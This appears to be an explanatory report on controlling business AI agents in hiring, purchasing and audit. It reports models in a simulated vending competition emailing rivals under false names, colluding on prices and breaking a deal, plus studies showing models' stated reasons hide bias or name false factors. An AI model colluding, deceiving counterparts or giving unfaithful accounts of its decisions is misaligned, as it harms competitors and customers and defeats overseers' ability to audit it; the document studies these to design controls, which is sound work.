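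In its November 10 response, Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It says its technology considers only job qualifications and that it tests its products for bias. It also says that more than 11,500 organisations use its software, and that each configures it differently and makes its own decisions. The case concerns three features, built by two companies and trained on different data, and Workday says most customers never used one of them, Candidate Skills Match. On this view, a finding about one applicant at one employer would reveal little about another. Workday has asked Lin to refuse the new classes and break up the existing age group, whose members could then sue individually.

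As of mid-November, Lin had not ruled on either request. She plans a March 2027 hearing on the classes. No court has decided whether the tools disadvantaged any group, or whether Workday in fact acted as its customers' agent. Because Mobley sued no employers, the case will not determine their liability. Other lawsuits may also leave such questions open. *Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI* (Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy, 2026) discusses two recent decisions showing that an employer can defeat a discrimination claim without the court deciding whether it used AI.

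### The argument over "agent"

Chang argues that the theory of vendor liability never depended on the EEOC. Congress did not define "agent" in the discrimination laws, and under a 1992 Supreme Court decision an undefined term of this kind keeps its ordinary common-law meaning. Some lawyers concluded that the theory had lost its support after the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference in *Loper Bright* (2024) and the EEOC withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring in January 2025. *Chevron* deference was the rule that courts should accept a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law.

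At common law, an agent acts on someone else's behalf and subject to that person's control. Control is difficult to establish here because an employer can't inspect the vendor's model or direct how it scores each CV. Chang argues that a right to control is enough, even if the employer seldom uses it. Employers can switch features off, audit the results, override a score or cancel the contract.

Workday relies on much the same facts to argue that its customers make the decisions. The two positions are partly compatible, since an employer can keep the power to overrule a vendor and still leave nearly every decision to it. Chang therefore proposes looking at how much weight recruiters give the software's output. Under this test, the vendor is an agent if recruiters almost never depart from its recommendations, but not if they treat them as one factor among several.

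This test makes sense for a single employer, but it creates a problem for a group claim because whether Workday is an agent would depend on whether recruiters follow its scores, and they may follow them closely at one company and ignore them at another. Workday makes a similar argument against the classes. In the 2025 order, Lin avoided this problem, at least for now, by considering whether the AI took part in the process and setting aside how much weight each employer gave it.

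Chang also cites agreement between the judge, California's regulators and the plaintiffs' lawyers as evidence that the theory is sound. The lawyers were arguing for their clients, so their agreement adds little. California's rule matters more, because it binds employers and vendors there however the federal courts interpret "agent".

### One agent, several stages

Most of these rules assume that an employer uses a tool to make a decision. An agent works in stages, from searching for candidates to rejecting them, and the law can treat each stage differently.

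An agent might reject an applicant for lacking a driving licence because the employer requires one. Under Lin's 2025 order, screening on criteria that the employer alone selected is not a recommendation by Workday. If the employer instead tells the agent to find "reliable people" and the agent begins to mark down applicants with career gaps, the vendor's system has supplied the criterion. A single rejection can depend on both kinds of criteria, so the employer needs to know which ones it set and which the agent inferred.

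Companies may also disagree about whether features belong to the same tool. After Workday bought HiredScore, which made two of the disputed features, it argued that those features were a separate product. In July 2025 Lin included them in the age claim anyway, because they also score and rank applicants. Chang concludes that the software's function in hiring is what matters, regardless of its brand or code. An employer that buys three products and connects them through an agent should expect a court to examine the whole process.

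Chang cites *Connecticut v. Teal*, a 1982 US Supreme Court case which held that applicants can challenge a discriminatory part of a selection process even if the final numbers are balanced. So an employer whose CV filter disadvantages women can't make up for it by favouring them at interview.

Laws that require notice to applicants do not help people whose profiles the agent's search skipped. Only the employer and its vendor can find out whether the search overlooks older workers, and to do so they must compare the people it finds with the people who could do the job.

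## Letting an agent change orders in a supply chain

When a purchasing agent changes an order, the supplier may start buying materials, booking lorries or turning away other customers, so a mistake becomes more expensive the longer it goes unnoticed. A series of reasonable changes can also do damage by causing large swings in what the supplier has to produce.

### Which changes cost most

The table ranks five kinds of change by what a mistake might cost. It uses invented figures for the retailer in the earlier example, which now has 1,500 heaters on order at €40 each.

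| Change | Possible mistake | Cost | Hard to undo once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | The new supplier's heaters fail a safety test | €60,000 | The new supplier accepts and the old one fills the gap in its schedule |
| Quantity | 500 unwanted heaters sell for €25 each | €7,500 | The supplier accepts |
| Shipping method | Air freight adds €4 per heater | €6,000 | The carrier collects the goods |
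| Price | The agent agrees to pay €2 more per heater | €3,000 | The supplier receives the agreement |
| Delivery date | A week's delay loses 200 sales worth €10 each in profit | €2,000 | The supplier reschedules production |

These changes rank differently by how quickly they become final. Agreement to a supplier's higher price is usually final first, as soon as the supplier receives the message. A larger quantity becomes final when the supplier accepts it, which may take seconds if the supplier also uses software. A new delivery date may stay open for days, and the shipping method may stay open until the goods leave. Changing supplier takes longest, but it can be hard to reverse because the old supplier may not want the business back.

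Both rankings vary by trade. If a €1 part arriving a day late would stop an assembly line, the delivery date matters more than anything else in the order.

### How sensible orders cause large swings

Executives at Procter & Gamble noticed that parents bought Pampers nappies at a fairly steady rate, but retailers' orders varied a good deal and distributors' orders to the factory varied even more. They called this the bullwhip effect.

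Suppose the retailer sells about 1,000 heaters a week. Its agent forecasts weekly sales as the average of the last four weeks. Deliveries take two weeks, so the agent aims to have two weeks' forecast sales in stock or on order. In one cold week, sales rise to 1,200. The four-week average rises by 50, so the two-week target rises by 100. The agent orders 1,200 heaters to replace those sold and 100 more to reach the new target. Four weeks later, the cold week drops out of the average, the target falls by 100 and the agent orders only 900. A one-week rise of 200 in sales has made the supplier's weekly orders vary by 400.

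Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, worked out how large this effect is. If demand in each period is independent of the last, and the retailer forecasts from a moving average over p periods with a lead time of L periods, then

Var(orders) / Var(demand) ≥ 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

The formula follows from the heater example. Without extra safety stock, each order equals (1 + L/p) times the latest demand minus L/p times the demand that has just dropped out of the average. Because these two demands are independent, the variance of the order equals the variance of demand multiplied by (1 + L/p)² + (L/p)², which gives the right-hand side. With a lead time of two weeks, the variance of orders is at least 2.5 times that of demand if the agent averages four weeks, and at least 1.48 times if it averages ten.

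The swings multiply along the chain when each supplier forecasts from the orders it receives. A book chapter by the same researchers, *The Bullwhip Effect*, extends the formula to longer chains. The table applies it to three companies, each with a two-week lead time, and shows the variance of each company's orders as a multiple of the variance in customer demand.

| Company placing the order | Four-week average, sees only orders | Four-week average, sees customer sales | Ten-week average, sees only orders |
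|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Distributor | 6.3 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| Manufacturer | 15.6 | 8.5 | 3.2 |

Sharing customer sales with every company reduces the swings but doesn't remove them. The model is a simple one that assumes average demand stays constant and companies can return excess stock for free, although simulations by Chen and colleagues suggest the second assumption makes little difference.

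An agent can make the problem worse by reacting quickly. If deliveries take 14 days and the agent re-forecasts every day from the last seven days' sales, the formula gives a multiple of at least 13. Averaging 70 days of sales would lower that minimum to 1.48. A longer average also responds more slowly to a real change in demand, so the company has to balance steadier orders against a faster response.

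Checking each order separately would miss this. A rule that blocked any order more than 50 per cent away from normal would have allowed the orders for 1,300 and 900 heaters. A limit on each change wouldn't help either, because the agent could make a larger change in several steps. The company therefore needs limits on how often the agent changes its orders and on the total change over a period, as well as on each order.

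### Language models in the beer game

The formula assumes that each company follows its ordering rule exactly, but a language model may order different amounts in the same situation. Researchers have studied the consequences with the beer distribution game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s. Every week, a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide how much beer to order. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and deliveries take about two weeks. Each unsold case costs $0.50 a week, and each late case costs $1 a week.

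Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, gave each role in a 20-week supply chain game to a language-model agent and compared the results with those of student teams at Georgia Tech. The best AI arrangement cost $652 on average, 80 per cent less than the students' average of $3,207, which was raised by a few disastrous games. The median student team spent $1,735, less than GPT-5 mini's average of $2,142 without added controls, and the best student team spent $696.

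Averages also hide how much the agents' results varied. The researchers ran a 25-week game 30 times for each model, with the same customer demand every time.

| Agents | Average cost | Highest cost | Standard deviation as share of average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | $4,026 | $8,912 | 52% |
| GPT-5 mini | $3,927 | $8,644 | 45% |
| Qwen-3 4B | $1,585 | $2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B with a spending cap | about $1,240 | about $1,570 | 12% |
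| Qwen-3 4B after special training | $952 | $1,353 | 13% |

The retailer's orders hardly differed between runs, but the differences grew at each step towards the factory and also grew over time. Long and colleagues call this the "agent bullwhip". They divide the variance of an order, q, into two parts:

Var(q) = Var(E[q | D]) + E[Var(q | D)]

D is the pattern of customer demand. The first term is the variation that customers cause, and the second is the variation that remains when demand is the same every time. In a simplified model of the chain, the second term also multiplies from company to company. For example, suppose each agent's stock target varies at random with a standard deviation of one case, the lead time is two weeks and each forecast gives a weight of 0.2 to the latest order. By the fourth company, the standard deviation of orders is at least 7.5 cases. In the experiments, the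 factory's orders also varied widely even when customers bought exactly four cases every week.

Long and colleagues found that the instability remained even when they asked the model for 10 and then 100 answers per decision and used the most common one. They conclude that the models lack a sound ordering policy and repeat the same errors, such as failing to count beer already on its way. A company would therefore gain little by having an agent recheck its own order before sending it.

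The spending cap worked much better. It limited each agent's total spending, so an agent could not respond to a shortage with a huge order. For Qwen-3 4B, it cut the average cost by 22 per cent and the highest cost by 45 per cent without retraining. This supports limits on totals, but the researchers set the cap at twice total customer demand, which they knew in advance. A retailer doesn't know how many heaters it will sell this winter, and a cap based on a poor guess could be too high to help or so low that it causes shortages.

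Training the model on simulated supply chains produced the lowest costs, but only when the training used the whole chain's costs. When each agent was trained on its own company's costs, the chain did worse than with no training. Independent companies seldom share their costs with each other, so most will have to rely on caps.

Telling every agent the current week's customer demand cut GPT-5 mini's costs by 18 per cent and Llama 4 Maverick's by 25 per cent. But adding five weeks of history and an analysis made the more advanced models do worse than with current demand alone. In *Ripple Effect Protocol* (2025), agents also told each other how they would adjust an order if conditions changed, such as ordering five units fewer if the supplier's capacity improved. Total cost fell from $7,300 to $4,251. After a jump in demand, orders settled within three or four rounds, compared with more than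 ten without the protocol.

Long and colleagues tested models that are smaller or older than the leading models of late 2026, so the costs in their tests are a poor guide to those a current agent would incur. The bullwhip effect will probably persist even with better models, because delays and partial information cause it even when every company orders sensibly.

### Simulated vending machines

A newer test, *AutoVend* (October 2026), covers more of a buyer's job than setting a single number each week. It puts a language-model agent in charge of a network of vending machines. Stock in the shared warehouse earns nothing until someone loads it into a machine, and every visit to a machine costs money. Four of the five agents did worse than a conventional set of inventory rules.

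This result should matter to any company that already has reordering software. The agent has to outperform the existing rules, and comparing it with an overworked buyer may make it look better than it is. A sensible arrangement would leave routine reordering to the rules and use the agent for what they can't handle, such as reading a supplier's email about a delayed ship and proposing a different delivery date.

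*AutoVend* follows an older series of tests. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), an agent ran a single vending machine by searching for products, emailing suppliers and instructing a second agent that handled the physical work. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a later version that lasts a simulated year and includes dishonest suppliers and delivery problems. Andon Labs, the AI safety testing company that developed both, has since made models compete with each other.

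Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 could email one another under false names. They began to coordinate prices once they learned that their vending machines would compete on the same street. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

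Companies that agree on a minimum price with competitors could face prosecution. A purchasing agent has no reason to write to its company's competitors, but it may deal with a supplier that also serves them. The company should therefore restrict whom the agent can contact as well as how much it can spend.

### A shop with real customers

There are few public accounts of agents ordering real goods. One of the most detailed is *Project Vend*, by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop from a small refrigerator in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent chose the stock, set prices and decided when to reorder.

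The agent lost money. After an employee asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted them too, and the agent quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. Its steepest loss came from buying many metal cubes to sell for less than it had paid. It also turned down a customer's offer of $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online. For a time, it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist.

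The second phase, which Anthropic (2025) reported that December, used newer models and better tools. The shop expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic thinks one of the most useful changes was making the agent check prices and delivery times before it answered a request. This raised prices and lengthened waiting times, but made both more realistic. The agent still could not pay for anything, so a person checked every purchase.

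Anthropic also added a second agent as the shop's "CEO", with authority over financial decisions. This agent approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic notes that the two agents ran on the same model and shared many weaknesses. KPMG warns about the same problem in finance workflows. Large order changes therefore need approval from a person or a fixed rule.

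Another failure involved too little money for any spending limit to catch. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to go ahead with 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260 in total, until a colleague pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. The agents had no authority to make that kind of contract and didn't recognise that they were making one.

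Anthropic later let Wall Street Journal reporters test the system in their newsroom. According to Futurism, the agent started with $1,000 and ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, which ruined the business. The reporters were trying to make it fail. Suppliers are usually less hostile, but they also have a reason to persuade a purchasing agent to buy more.

All of these figures come from the company that makes the model, and the shop was an experiment in which employees enjoyed causing trouble. The experiment shows the kinds of mistakes an agent can make with real money, but not how often an agent would make them in a large purchasing department.

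### When an agent's order binds the company

A company whose agent orders too many heaters is unlikely to get out of the purchase by arguing that no person agreed to it. In the United States, the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 prevents courts from rejecting a contract solely because an "electronic agent" helped form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the party it would bind. The term covers any program that acts without a person reviewing the action at the time. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, two companies' programs can form a contract even if nobody at either company knew about it.

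The uniform act also covers errors, but it gives a company little protection from its own agent's mistakes. If a person types 1,000 instead of 100 into a supplier's ordering software and the software offers no chance to correct it, that person can cancel the order by acting promptly. Only individuals have this protection, so it doesn't help a retailer whose agent sends the wrong number.

Another provision is more useful to companies. Suppose the retailer and supplier agree that the supplier's system will request confirmation of any change above 25 per cent. If the retailer follows the procedure but the supplier's system skips the request and so misses an error, the retailer can avoid its effect. Such a procedure is worth putting in the contract.

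The main international text is the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted in July 2024 (UN Information Service, 2024). It has legal force only in countries that enact it. It covers changes and cancellations as well as new contracts, and it applies to systems whose output is unpredictable. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, an automated system's action counts as the action of whoever uses the system for that purpose, and an unexpected result alone doesn't change this.

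Countries can add an optional rule for unexpected actions. Under it, the supplier can't rely on an order if the retailer could not reasonably have expected its system to send it, and the supplier knew or should have known that the retailer didn't expect it. If the agent ordered 150,000 heaters for a chain that normally buys 1,000, the supplier would have trouble claiming that it noticed nothing odd. The retailer would almost certainly have to pay for an order of 1,500.

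An error that nobody notices until the next day can lead to a lawsuit, as a Singapore case shows. B2C2 used a program to trade cryptocurrency on an exchange run by Quoine. After a failure in Quoine's software, B2C2's program sold Ether for Bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine saw the error the next day and reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued, as Clifford Chance's *Singapore Court of Appeal allows Claims against Cryptocurrency Exchange* (2020) recounts.

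In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered trades made by computer programs. Quoine had reversed the trades and argued that they were invalid because one side had made them by mistake. Such a defence usually depends on whether the other side knew of the mistake. Because programs had made these trades, the majority looked at what B2C2's programmer knew. According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading*, the test is whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would ever accept the program's offer, and acted to take advantage of that. The relevant period runs from writing the program until the contract is made. The majority rejected the defence and held that Quoine had broken its contract by reversing the trades. Lord Mance dissented.

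The majority's test suits the programs in that case, which were deterministic, as Fountain Court Chambers' *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) points out. A language model's actions are much harder to predict, so a court would have to decide whose knowledge counts, perhaps that of the employee who wrote the agent's instructions or approved its limits. Courts outside Singapore don't have to follow the decision either. Even so, a company that finds a mistaken order should contact the supplier at once and ask to change it, because a company that cancels unilaterally, as Quoine did, may be in breach of contract.

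### Limits that suit order changes

The company will probably have to honour what its agent sends, so most of the safeguards have to apply before an order is sent. Purchasing departments already use several controls that also work for agents, and the control gate can enforce them.

A frozen period is the time before delivery when the agent can't change an order. Outside it, a change band limits how far the quantity may move. Suppose the heater supplier buys parts six weeks before delivery and starts assembly two weeks before. The retailer could set these limits:

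| Time until delivery | What the agent may change alone |
|---|---|
| Less than 2 weeks | Nothing |
| 2 to 6 weeks | Quantity by up to 10% in total |
| More than 6 weeks | Quantity by up to 30% in total, once a week at most |

The gate should measure each band from the quantity the buyer last approved. If it measures from the agent's latest figure, the agent can make several small changes that together exceed the band. A separate limit should cover all open orders for the same product, because an agent that can't enlarge one order may place another. Frequent reductions also need limits because, although they cost the retailer little at the time, the supplier may respond by raising prices.

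Under these limits, the retailer will sell out during a real cold spell while its agent waits, so a buyer needs a quick way to approve an exception. A frozen period longer than the supplier needs also makes the retailer commit earlier, which lengthens the lead time in the bullwhip formula. With a four-week average, increasing that lead time from two weeks to four doubles the minimum variance of orders from 2.5 to 5 times that of demand.

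An approved supplier list lets the agent move orders between companies that the buyer has already checked for quality, price and legal compliance. The agent can suggest a new supplier but can't add one. The list should also name the products and types of contract the agent may use with each supplier. This restriction would have stopped the onion deal, which a limit on quantity or spending probably wouldn't have caught. The agent could accept price decreases and hold every increase for a buyer to review.

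The company can also simulate the agent's orders before releasing them. Planning software can add a proposed change to the existing orders and show whether the goods will fit in the warehouse, whether the company can pay for them and how much stock will remain if sales return to normal. An order for 500 extra heaters might look reasonable until the simulation shows that 800 are already on their way.

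Before the agent sends any real orders, the company should run it many times on the same past season, and run its existing reordering rules on the same data. The beer game results suggest looking at the agent's worst runs as well as the average, and at how much the supplier's orders vary from week to week. If the agent saves 5 per cent on average but doubles the stock left over in its worst run, the existing rules may be the better choice for routine orders.

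## Keeping records that let someone reconstruct a decision

After an agent acts, an auditor may ask why the company paid an invoice, a job applicant may ask why they were turned down, or a supplier may dispute the quantity it agreed to deliver. The company can answer only from what it recorded at the time, so it has to decide what to record before the agent starts work.

### One past action, from start to finish

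Acciarri and Sullivan suggest testing whether the company could reconstruct any of the agent's transactions that an auditor picked at random, from the first step to the final entry, across every system involved. For the bearings invoice, the records are spread across the mailbox, the agent, the warehouse system, the control gate, the ledger and the bank, each with its own log and reference number. If nothing links the logs, staff have to match entries by amount and time, which fails when two suppliers each receive €4,800 on the same afternoon. A shared transaction number, assigned when the invoice arrives, prevents this.

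*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists five things an auditor has to establish: what happened, in what context, whether it followed the rules, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. Context is easy to neglect. In one of the paper's examples, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the second version. If the log held only the sent email, an auditor could not tell it from one that went out at the first attempt.

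One missing field can make a rule impossible to check. Suppose staff may not approve their own payment requests, but the log records only who approved each request, not who submitted it. An auditor can't tell from the log whether staff obeyed the rule.

### What the record contains

The table gives invented records for the three earlier cases.

| Field | Invoice | Applicant | Order change |
|---|---|---|---|
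| Agent and owner | Invoice agent; payables manager | Hiring agent; head of recruitment | Order agent; purchasing manager |
| Source documents | Supplier's PDF, order, two delivery records | CV, the fields the agent extracted from it, job description | Sales, stock and open orders that day |
| Model and prompt version | Model 4.1, instructions 12 | Model 4.1, instructions 7 | Model 4.1, instructions 3 |
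| Tools called | Order lookup, delivery lookup, payment request | CV reader, scoring tool, email | Forecasting tool, supplier's ordering system |
| Rule and threshold | Difference of up to 2% or €100, whichever is smaller | Top 40 go to a recruiter | Up to 30% from the quantity a buyer last approved |
| Agent's output | Pay €4,800 | 41st of 600 | Raise 1,000 heaters to 1,500 |
| Gate result | Held March 4, allowed March 6 | Held for a recruiter | Held for a buyer |
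| Approver | None required under the rule | Recruiter | Buyer |
| Outcome | Paid March 20 | Refusal sent March 9 | Supplier accepted March 5 |
| Reversal | None | Application reopened March 16 | Supplier agreed to cut 200 on March 18 |

An auditor who opens the invoice record finds a payment for 400 bearings and a first delivery of 380. The €240 shortfall exceeded the €96 tolerance, so the gate held the payment. On March 6 the warehouse recorded another 20 bearings from a second lorry, the agent proposed the payment again and the gate allowed it. The auditor can check the main steps against the warehouse's records, the gate's log and the bank statement, none of which the agent controls. If the record held only the final entry, the auditor couldn't rule out that the agent had kept trying until a payment went through.

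If no one approved a decision, the approver field should contain the reason, because a blank could also mean that the software lost the name. A reversal should be a new entry linked to the old one, so that the original decision stays visible.

For the applicant, the fields the agent extracted from the CV matter as much as the CV itself. Comparing the two shows whether the agent misread the applicant's experience. If it did, the employer can search for other applicants whose CVs had the same layout. For the order, the time the supplier accepted matters most, because after that the retailer could no longer change the quantity without the supplier's agreement.

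Sure also sets out the minimum to store about each rule check: the rule's identifier and version, the facts it evaluated, the result, the time and any exception. The company should store the agent's output as well, because the same model may give a different answer next time and the vendor may have withdrawn that version of the model.

Gong and colleagues counted how many of 13 evidence fields each arrangement in their prototype filled. The agent that acted directly filled 5, the one with checks inside its own software filled 7, and the separate gate filled all 13. Only the gate's records contained enough information to replay the decisions, and they did so in all 48 scenarios. The count does not measure whether the information in the fields was true.

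The record of a single decision may be split among several companies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says developers should build logging that captures inputs, tool calls, outputs and reasoning, and deployers should configure and protect it. Whoever operates the layer that coordinates the agents has to keep the record coherent across organisations. An employer that connects three vendors' hiring tools takes on that job, so its contracts should guarantee access to each vendor's logs.

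Reconstructing a decision without logs works poorly. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's text so that an auditor can later work out which agent wrote what. When every agent's identifier was removed, the method identified the right agent only 21 to 24 per cent of the time, compared with at most 4 per cent for the alternatives.

### Protecting the log

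An editable log is weak evidence even if nobody has edited it. Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of protection. At the lowest, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. An append-only log prevents deletion and reordering. A hash-chained log goes further by computing a code for each entry from its contents and the previous entry's code:

hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

If someone changes the March 4 hold to "allowed", the codes for that entry and every later one no longer match. At the highest level, the system also signs entries digitally, so that an outsider can verify them without trusting the company's software. In tests of Aegis, a program that checks an agent's tool calls and keeps signed, chained records, the whole process added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, so speed is a poor reason to go without it.

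A signed entry can still be false, and a chain doesn't reveal an action that never entered the log, such as a payment through an old service account. To find such payments, the company has to start from the bank statement and look for a decision record behind each payment.

### Documents that come from outsiders

A separate problem is that the auditor usually gets the supplier's PDF from the company, not from the supplier. Paragraph .10A of the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the standard on audit evidence for US public companies, addresses this. The paragraph applies to audits of fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025, so it first affects calendar-year companies in their 2026 audits.

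When a company gives its auditor electronic information that it received from an outside source, such as shipping documents or cash receipts, the auditor has to understand where the information came from and how the company received, stored and processed it, including any changes. The auditor must then either test whether the company modified the information or test the controls over it.

PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025) allows the auditor to skip that separate testing in some cases, but only if the auditor has concluded that there is no more than a remote possibility that someone modified the information in a way that makes it unreliable for the audit.

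Two cases in PCAOB's *Examples of Evaluating the Reliability of External Information* (2025), which is staff guidance, not a rule, show when an auditor needs to test information a company received from outside. In the first, a company stores PDF invoices from many small suppliers exactly as they arrived. The risk of misstatement is low, so the auditor needs no separate test. In the second, a company converts its bank's data feed into a format that its accounting system can hold, and the auditor has to test the converted data, for instance by comparing a selection of receipts with the bank statements.

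Neither case mentions AI, but an invoice agent can move a company from the first to the second. The agent doesn't alter the original PDF by reading it, so the auditor can still receive it as the supplier sent it. If the auditor instead receives a table of amounts that the agent extracted, the company has processed the information, and an extraction error would look like something the supplier wrote. The company should therefore save each PDF unaltered, with a hash computed on arrival, and keep the extracted fields separately.

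The agent's log is information the company produced, so the auditor has to test its accuracy and completeness, or the controls over them, and judge whether the log is detailed enough for the audit.

### Why the model's own reasons are weak evidence

The table has no field for the model's reasons because the reasons an agent gives may not describe what produced its decision. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) calls an explanation incomplete if it omits a factor that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites one that did not.

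Young (2026) measured omissions in *Lie to Me* by planting hints, such as a suggested answer, in 498 multiple-choice questions and examining the cases where the hint changed a model's answer. The 12 reasoning models tested, all with publicly available weights, acknowledged the hint in 39.7 to 89.9 per cent of those cases, depending on the model. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the models' working but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. A company that saves only the final answers may therefore lose most of the acknowledgements.

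Karvonen and Marks found the same weakness in hiring. When the models they tested made demonstrably biased choices between applicants, the written reasoning consistently gave neutral-sounding justifications, so a recruiter who read it would have found no sign of the bias.

Stated reasons can also be false. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, had small open models choose between possible answers to quiz questions and name what a rejected answer's profile lacked. About 32 per cent of the specific complaints were false, because the profile contained the supposedly missing fact. Where the fact was missing, Rastogi added a sentence supplying it and asked again. In one group of three models, this shifted the choice more than adding an irrelevant sentence did, so some of the stated reasons did affect the choice. A second group showed no clear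 effect.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), however, argues that models' explanations help predict how they will behave. It also reports a case in which Claude Sonnet 4.5's explanation failed to do so. The model predicted that a person earned more than $50,000 and gave occupation as the main reason. When the researchers changed the person from white to Black and from never married to divorced, the prediction reversed, although the explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status.

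Results from quiz questions can't give an error rate for invoices or CVs. A model's stated reasons may still help an engineer find a fault, but they fall well short of proof. The PCAOB's standard doesn't let an auditor conclude that a control works merely by asking the company's staff, and a model's explanation of itself deserves no more weight than the staff's answers.

### The gate's record as the explanation

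Gong and colleagues propose treating the gate's record, rather than the model's reasons, as the official explanation of why the system authorised an action. For the bearings, the first result's explanation would be a code meaning "quantity short by more than the tolerance", with the rule's version and the figures compared. An auditor can rerun that check and get the same result.

This works for the invoice because fixed rules decided whether to pay. For the applicant in 41st place, the gate's record can show that a recruiter approved the refusals and that only the top 40 went forward, but not why the model ranked the applicant 41st. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that their record may not meet other duties to explain decisions, particularly where a model's judgement determines the outcome.

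Even when a decision follows rules, a true reason may be of little use to the person who receives it. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) tested 20 language models on explaining refusals under seven sets of rules, including those for US public housing. In one case, a family had assets above the limit and owned a suitable home, either of which was enough to exclude it. The model's explanation included only the assets. If the family reduced its assets and applied again, it would be refused again.

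An explanation helps a refused person get a different decision only if it names something they could change in every independent reason for the refusal. When a refusal had two or more reasons, citing one correct reason almost never did this in six of the seven rule sets. The strongest commercial models gave usable explanations for 92 to 99 per cent of refusals with several reasons, but smaller models did much worse. Asking the models to list every rule that caused the refusal helped.

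An employer that screens on fixed requirements should generate its explanations from those requirements. An applicant who lacks both a driving licence and the minimum experience should be told about both. A model's ranking has no such requirements to list. The employer can correct a disputed fact and rerun the ranking to see whether the applicant moves up, but that tests one fact at a time. If the employer owes applicants a real explanation, it is safer to have a recruiter decide using written criteria and record the reasons before seeing the agent's ranking.

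### How long to keep it

Different laws set different minimum retention periods for parts of the same record. The table lists them as of the end of 2025.

| Record | Rule | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| US job applications | EEOC regulation, 29 CFR 1602.14 | One year from the record or the decision, whichever is later |
| California applications and automated-decision data | State civil rights rules | Four years |
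| Logs of high-risk AI systems | EU AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Six months |
| Technical documentation of those systems | EU AI Act, Article 18 | Ten years after the system goes on the market |
| Invoices in Germany | Commercial Code, section 257 | Eight years |
| Audit records of US public companies | SEC Regulation S-X, Rule 2-06 | Seven years after the audit ends |

The last rule applies to the auditor. US securities law requires the company itself to keep accurate books but doesn't set a single retention period. The EU has since postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, and US record-keeping rules are under review, so a company should check the current texts before it sets a retention schedule.

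A company that kept all its logs for only the six months in the AI Act would delete American hiring logs too early. In most US states, an applicant has 300 days to file a federal discrimination charge, and once one is filed, the employer must keep the relevant records until the case ends. The company also has to keep old instructions and thresholds for as long as it keeps records of the decisions made under them. If instructions 12 stayed in use for two years, their retention period should start with the last invoice they governed.

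### Privacy and lawsuits

A more detailed log makes a decision easier to reconstruct, but it also does more damage if it leaks. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a complete log may hold the task, the model's intermediate reasoning, personal data the agent retrieved and details of its access credentials. If the hiring agent copies all 600 CVs into its log at every step, the employer has several more copies of applicants' personal data to protect and eventually delete.

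The employer can instead keep one copy of each CV with restricted access and put only its location and hash in the log. When the retention period ends, the employer deletes the CV, and the log still records that a decision took place. Hashing doesn't hide short items such as telephone numbers, because a computer can try every possible number until one matches.

Logs can also become evidence in a lawsuit. In *Mobley*, Workday kept its bias tests confidential because its lawyers had directed them, but a log that software writes in the ordinary course of business is unlikely to get the same protection. The log might help defend an employer if it shows that the agent never received an applicant's age, or hurt the employer's case if it shows that a rule about career gaps removed hundreds of women.

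The model's reasoning is the hardest part of the record to justify keeping for years, because it is weak evidence of why the agent acted and a plaintiff can still quote it. Unless a law requires the company to keep it longer, a company could delete it sooner than the facts, rules and approvals. The company should set the retention period in advance, apply it to every case, and stop deleting as soon as it expects a dispute. If the reasoning is missing only from the cases that went wrong, a court may conclude that the company destroyed evidence.

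## Testing the controls and retesting after changes

A decision record shows what happened in one case, but the company also needs to know how a control will handle future cases. A handful of tests can show this for a fixed rule, but a model may need hundreds or thousands. Changing the model can also make the earlier results out of date.

### Why a fixed rule needs few tests

The control gate accepts a difference of up to €96 on the €4,800 bearings order, so a tester can submit one invoice that is €96 too high and another that is €96.01 too high. The tester then does the same on a larger order, where the limit is €100. If the gate allows the first invoice in each pair and holds the second, 200 more tests would add little, because the same input gives the same result until somebody changes the program.

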